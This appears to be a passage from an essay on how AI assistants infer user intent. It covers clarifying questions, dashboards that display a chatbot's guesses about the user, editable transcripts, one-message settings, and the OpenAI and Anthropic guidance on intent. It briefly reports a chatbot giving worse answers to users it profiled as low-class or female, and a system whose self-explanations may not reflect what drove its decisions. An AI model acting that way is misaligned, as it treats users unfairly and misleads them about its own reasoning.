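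People also accepted more of the faulty answers when the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). They may have assumed that the assistant had handled those parts properly.

This complicates the rule for when to ask. Suppose that in the painkiller example, one answer in ten also gives the wrong interval between doses, and that users accept errors at the rates in this experiment. If the assistant is 90% sure about the patient, asking whether the patient is an adult prevents ten misunderstandings per 100 requests, about four of which users would have accepted. Asking also raises the number of wrong intervals they accept from about four to six, but it is still worthwhile. At 95%, the two effects roughly cancel out.

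The harm from asking a question therefore goes beyond a brief interruption, and it grows with the stakes, because an extra unnoticed mistake matters more in a drug dose than in a poem. People might well check medical advice more carefully than a recommendation for a lock, so the real effect could be smaller. An assistant could also reduce the harm by repeating the user's requirements beside the answer and showing how the answer meets each one.

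Questions can also help people think. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) assigned 486 people to different ways of developing an idea. When the model rewrote people's ideas, the ideas improved but became more alike, and people felt less ownership of them. Reflective questions or suggestions from the model also improved the ideas, without these drawbacks. A second experiment with 640 people confirmed the findings. These questions were meant to get people to develop their own ideas, so they may encourage more scrutiny than a question about which lock someone prefers.

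### Showing users what the system has inferred

A product can display its guesses about the user, which lets the user spot a wrong one without being interrupted. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents TalkTuner, which adds a panel to a chatbot showing its guesses about the user's age, gender, education and social class. Small classifiers read these guesses from the model's internal activity rather than from the chatbot's own description. Users could correct a guess and have the chatbot answer again.

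A study of TalkTuner had 19 participants, most of them students or researchers. After six exchanges, the system's inferences about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, they were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

The panel helped people understand strange answers. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the chatbot had taken him for a woman. People also used the controls to look for bias by comparing answers under different settings. When one of them set social class to "low", the chatbot cut a requested ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

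Most participants wanted to see the panel, but five described the chatbot's guesses about them as uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Hiding the guesses wouldn't stop the model from making them, but a company that displays a profile may be tempted to store it or use it for advertising, which some participants feared. Correcting the panel can also be unpleasant, for example when someone has to tell a chatbot that they are poor.

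A correct profile can also mislead people. As with clarifying questions, they may take a sign that the chatbot understands them as a sign that its answer is right. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had profiled them, but a chatbot can know that its user is a 30-year-old woman with a degree and still be wrong about a drug dose.

SpotMe has a newer version of this kind of display, an audit panel that lists what the system detected, what it inferred was happening, and why it helped or stayed silent. Before seeing the panel, some participants had assumed SpotMe's silence was a delay. All 16 said that seeing these decisions to stay silent helped them understand how SpotMe worked.

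Five of them still couldn't tell how SpotMe inferred their needs from their actions. "How would it know I'm confused?" one asked. The panel's explanations are also less direct evidence than TalkTuner's readings, because SpotMe's language model generates them as part of its decision, and they may sound reasonable without describing what drove it. Some people also changed their behaviour to suit the system. One highlighted text on purpose because SpotMe was tracking clicks.

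Users could instead correct the material the system uses to infer their intent. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) describes an interface in which people can change earlier parts of a conversation, add a constraint or remove text that is no longer relevant. The lawyer who asked for a real case while the outline of her play was still in the conversation could delete the outline, but she would first have to realise that it had caused the misreading. The researchers tested the interface with 17 people, 15 of them technology professionals, who are probably better than most at identifying such causes.

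### Settings for one message

A setting that lasts for one message avoids this kind of leftover context, at least for the choice it controls. Users can't leave it on by accident, just as they couldn't with the held pedal that reduced mode errors in a text editor. Typing "write this one as a story" has much the same effect, but a button also reminds users that the choice exists.

The closest evidence from an AI product comes from *ImaginateAR* (Lee, Aleotti and colleagues, 2025), which tested an app for placing virtual objects in real surroundings, such as a dragon on a garden fence. Twenty people tried five tasks in three ways: working by hand, choosing from the AI's suggestions, and letting the AI decide. Twelve preferred working by hand and ten preferred choosing from suggestions, counting two people in both groups because they liked both equally. Letting the AI decide was the least popular.

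These overall preferences don't show how much the results differed between tasks. Both kinds of AI help met people's needs better than working alone when they were thinking of ideas, but working by hand was better for adjusting an object. When people could use the app freely, 18 of the 20 combined the AI with the manual tools, usually starting with the AI and then making changes themselves. Of the other two, one skipped the manual tools and one avoided the AI because it was slow.

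Someone who wants AI help with one step and manual control of the next has little use for a setting that stays on. But the people in this study could see what they were making and tell at once when the dragon was in the wrong place. A chat user who forgets to press "facts only" may never find out that it mattered. One-message settings therefore work best with a cautious default, so that a user who forgets the setting gets a duller answer rather than an invented one.

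### What the published rules tell models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on how their models should infer a user's intent. The guidance covers what to do when an instruction seems to conflict with its likely purpose, though neither company gives a formula like Horvitz's.

The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec generally favours the user's instruction over inferred intent, so a model may warn someone about an angry email but not overrule them. Users also have to ask explicitly for a different stance on the facts, though not for a different tone. This fits the rule for when to ask, because users notice an unwanted tone immediately but may never notice slanted facts, so a wrong guess about facts does more harm.

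Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on the goal behind a request, but warns against reading too much into the request. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument rewritten. If Claude notices a second bug while fixing the one a programmer asked about, it should mention the second but not necessarily fix it, which is similar to OpenAI's approach to the angry email. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

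For requests that might be harmful, the constitution suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. A user's explanation can still make a harmless purpose more likely, but Claude usually can't check it.

Neither company lets users switch off its prohibitions on the most serious harms, such as help with weapons that could kill many people or sexual material involving children. No mode, personality or stated purpose is supposed to change this.

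If a product shows users their profile and lets them correct the age in it, a correction can safely change the vocabulary or examples in an answer. But the correction shouldn't relax any protections by itself, and neither should typing an adult's date of birth.
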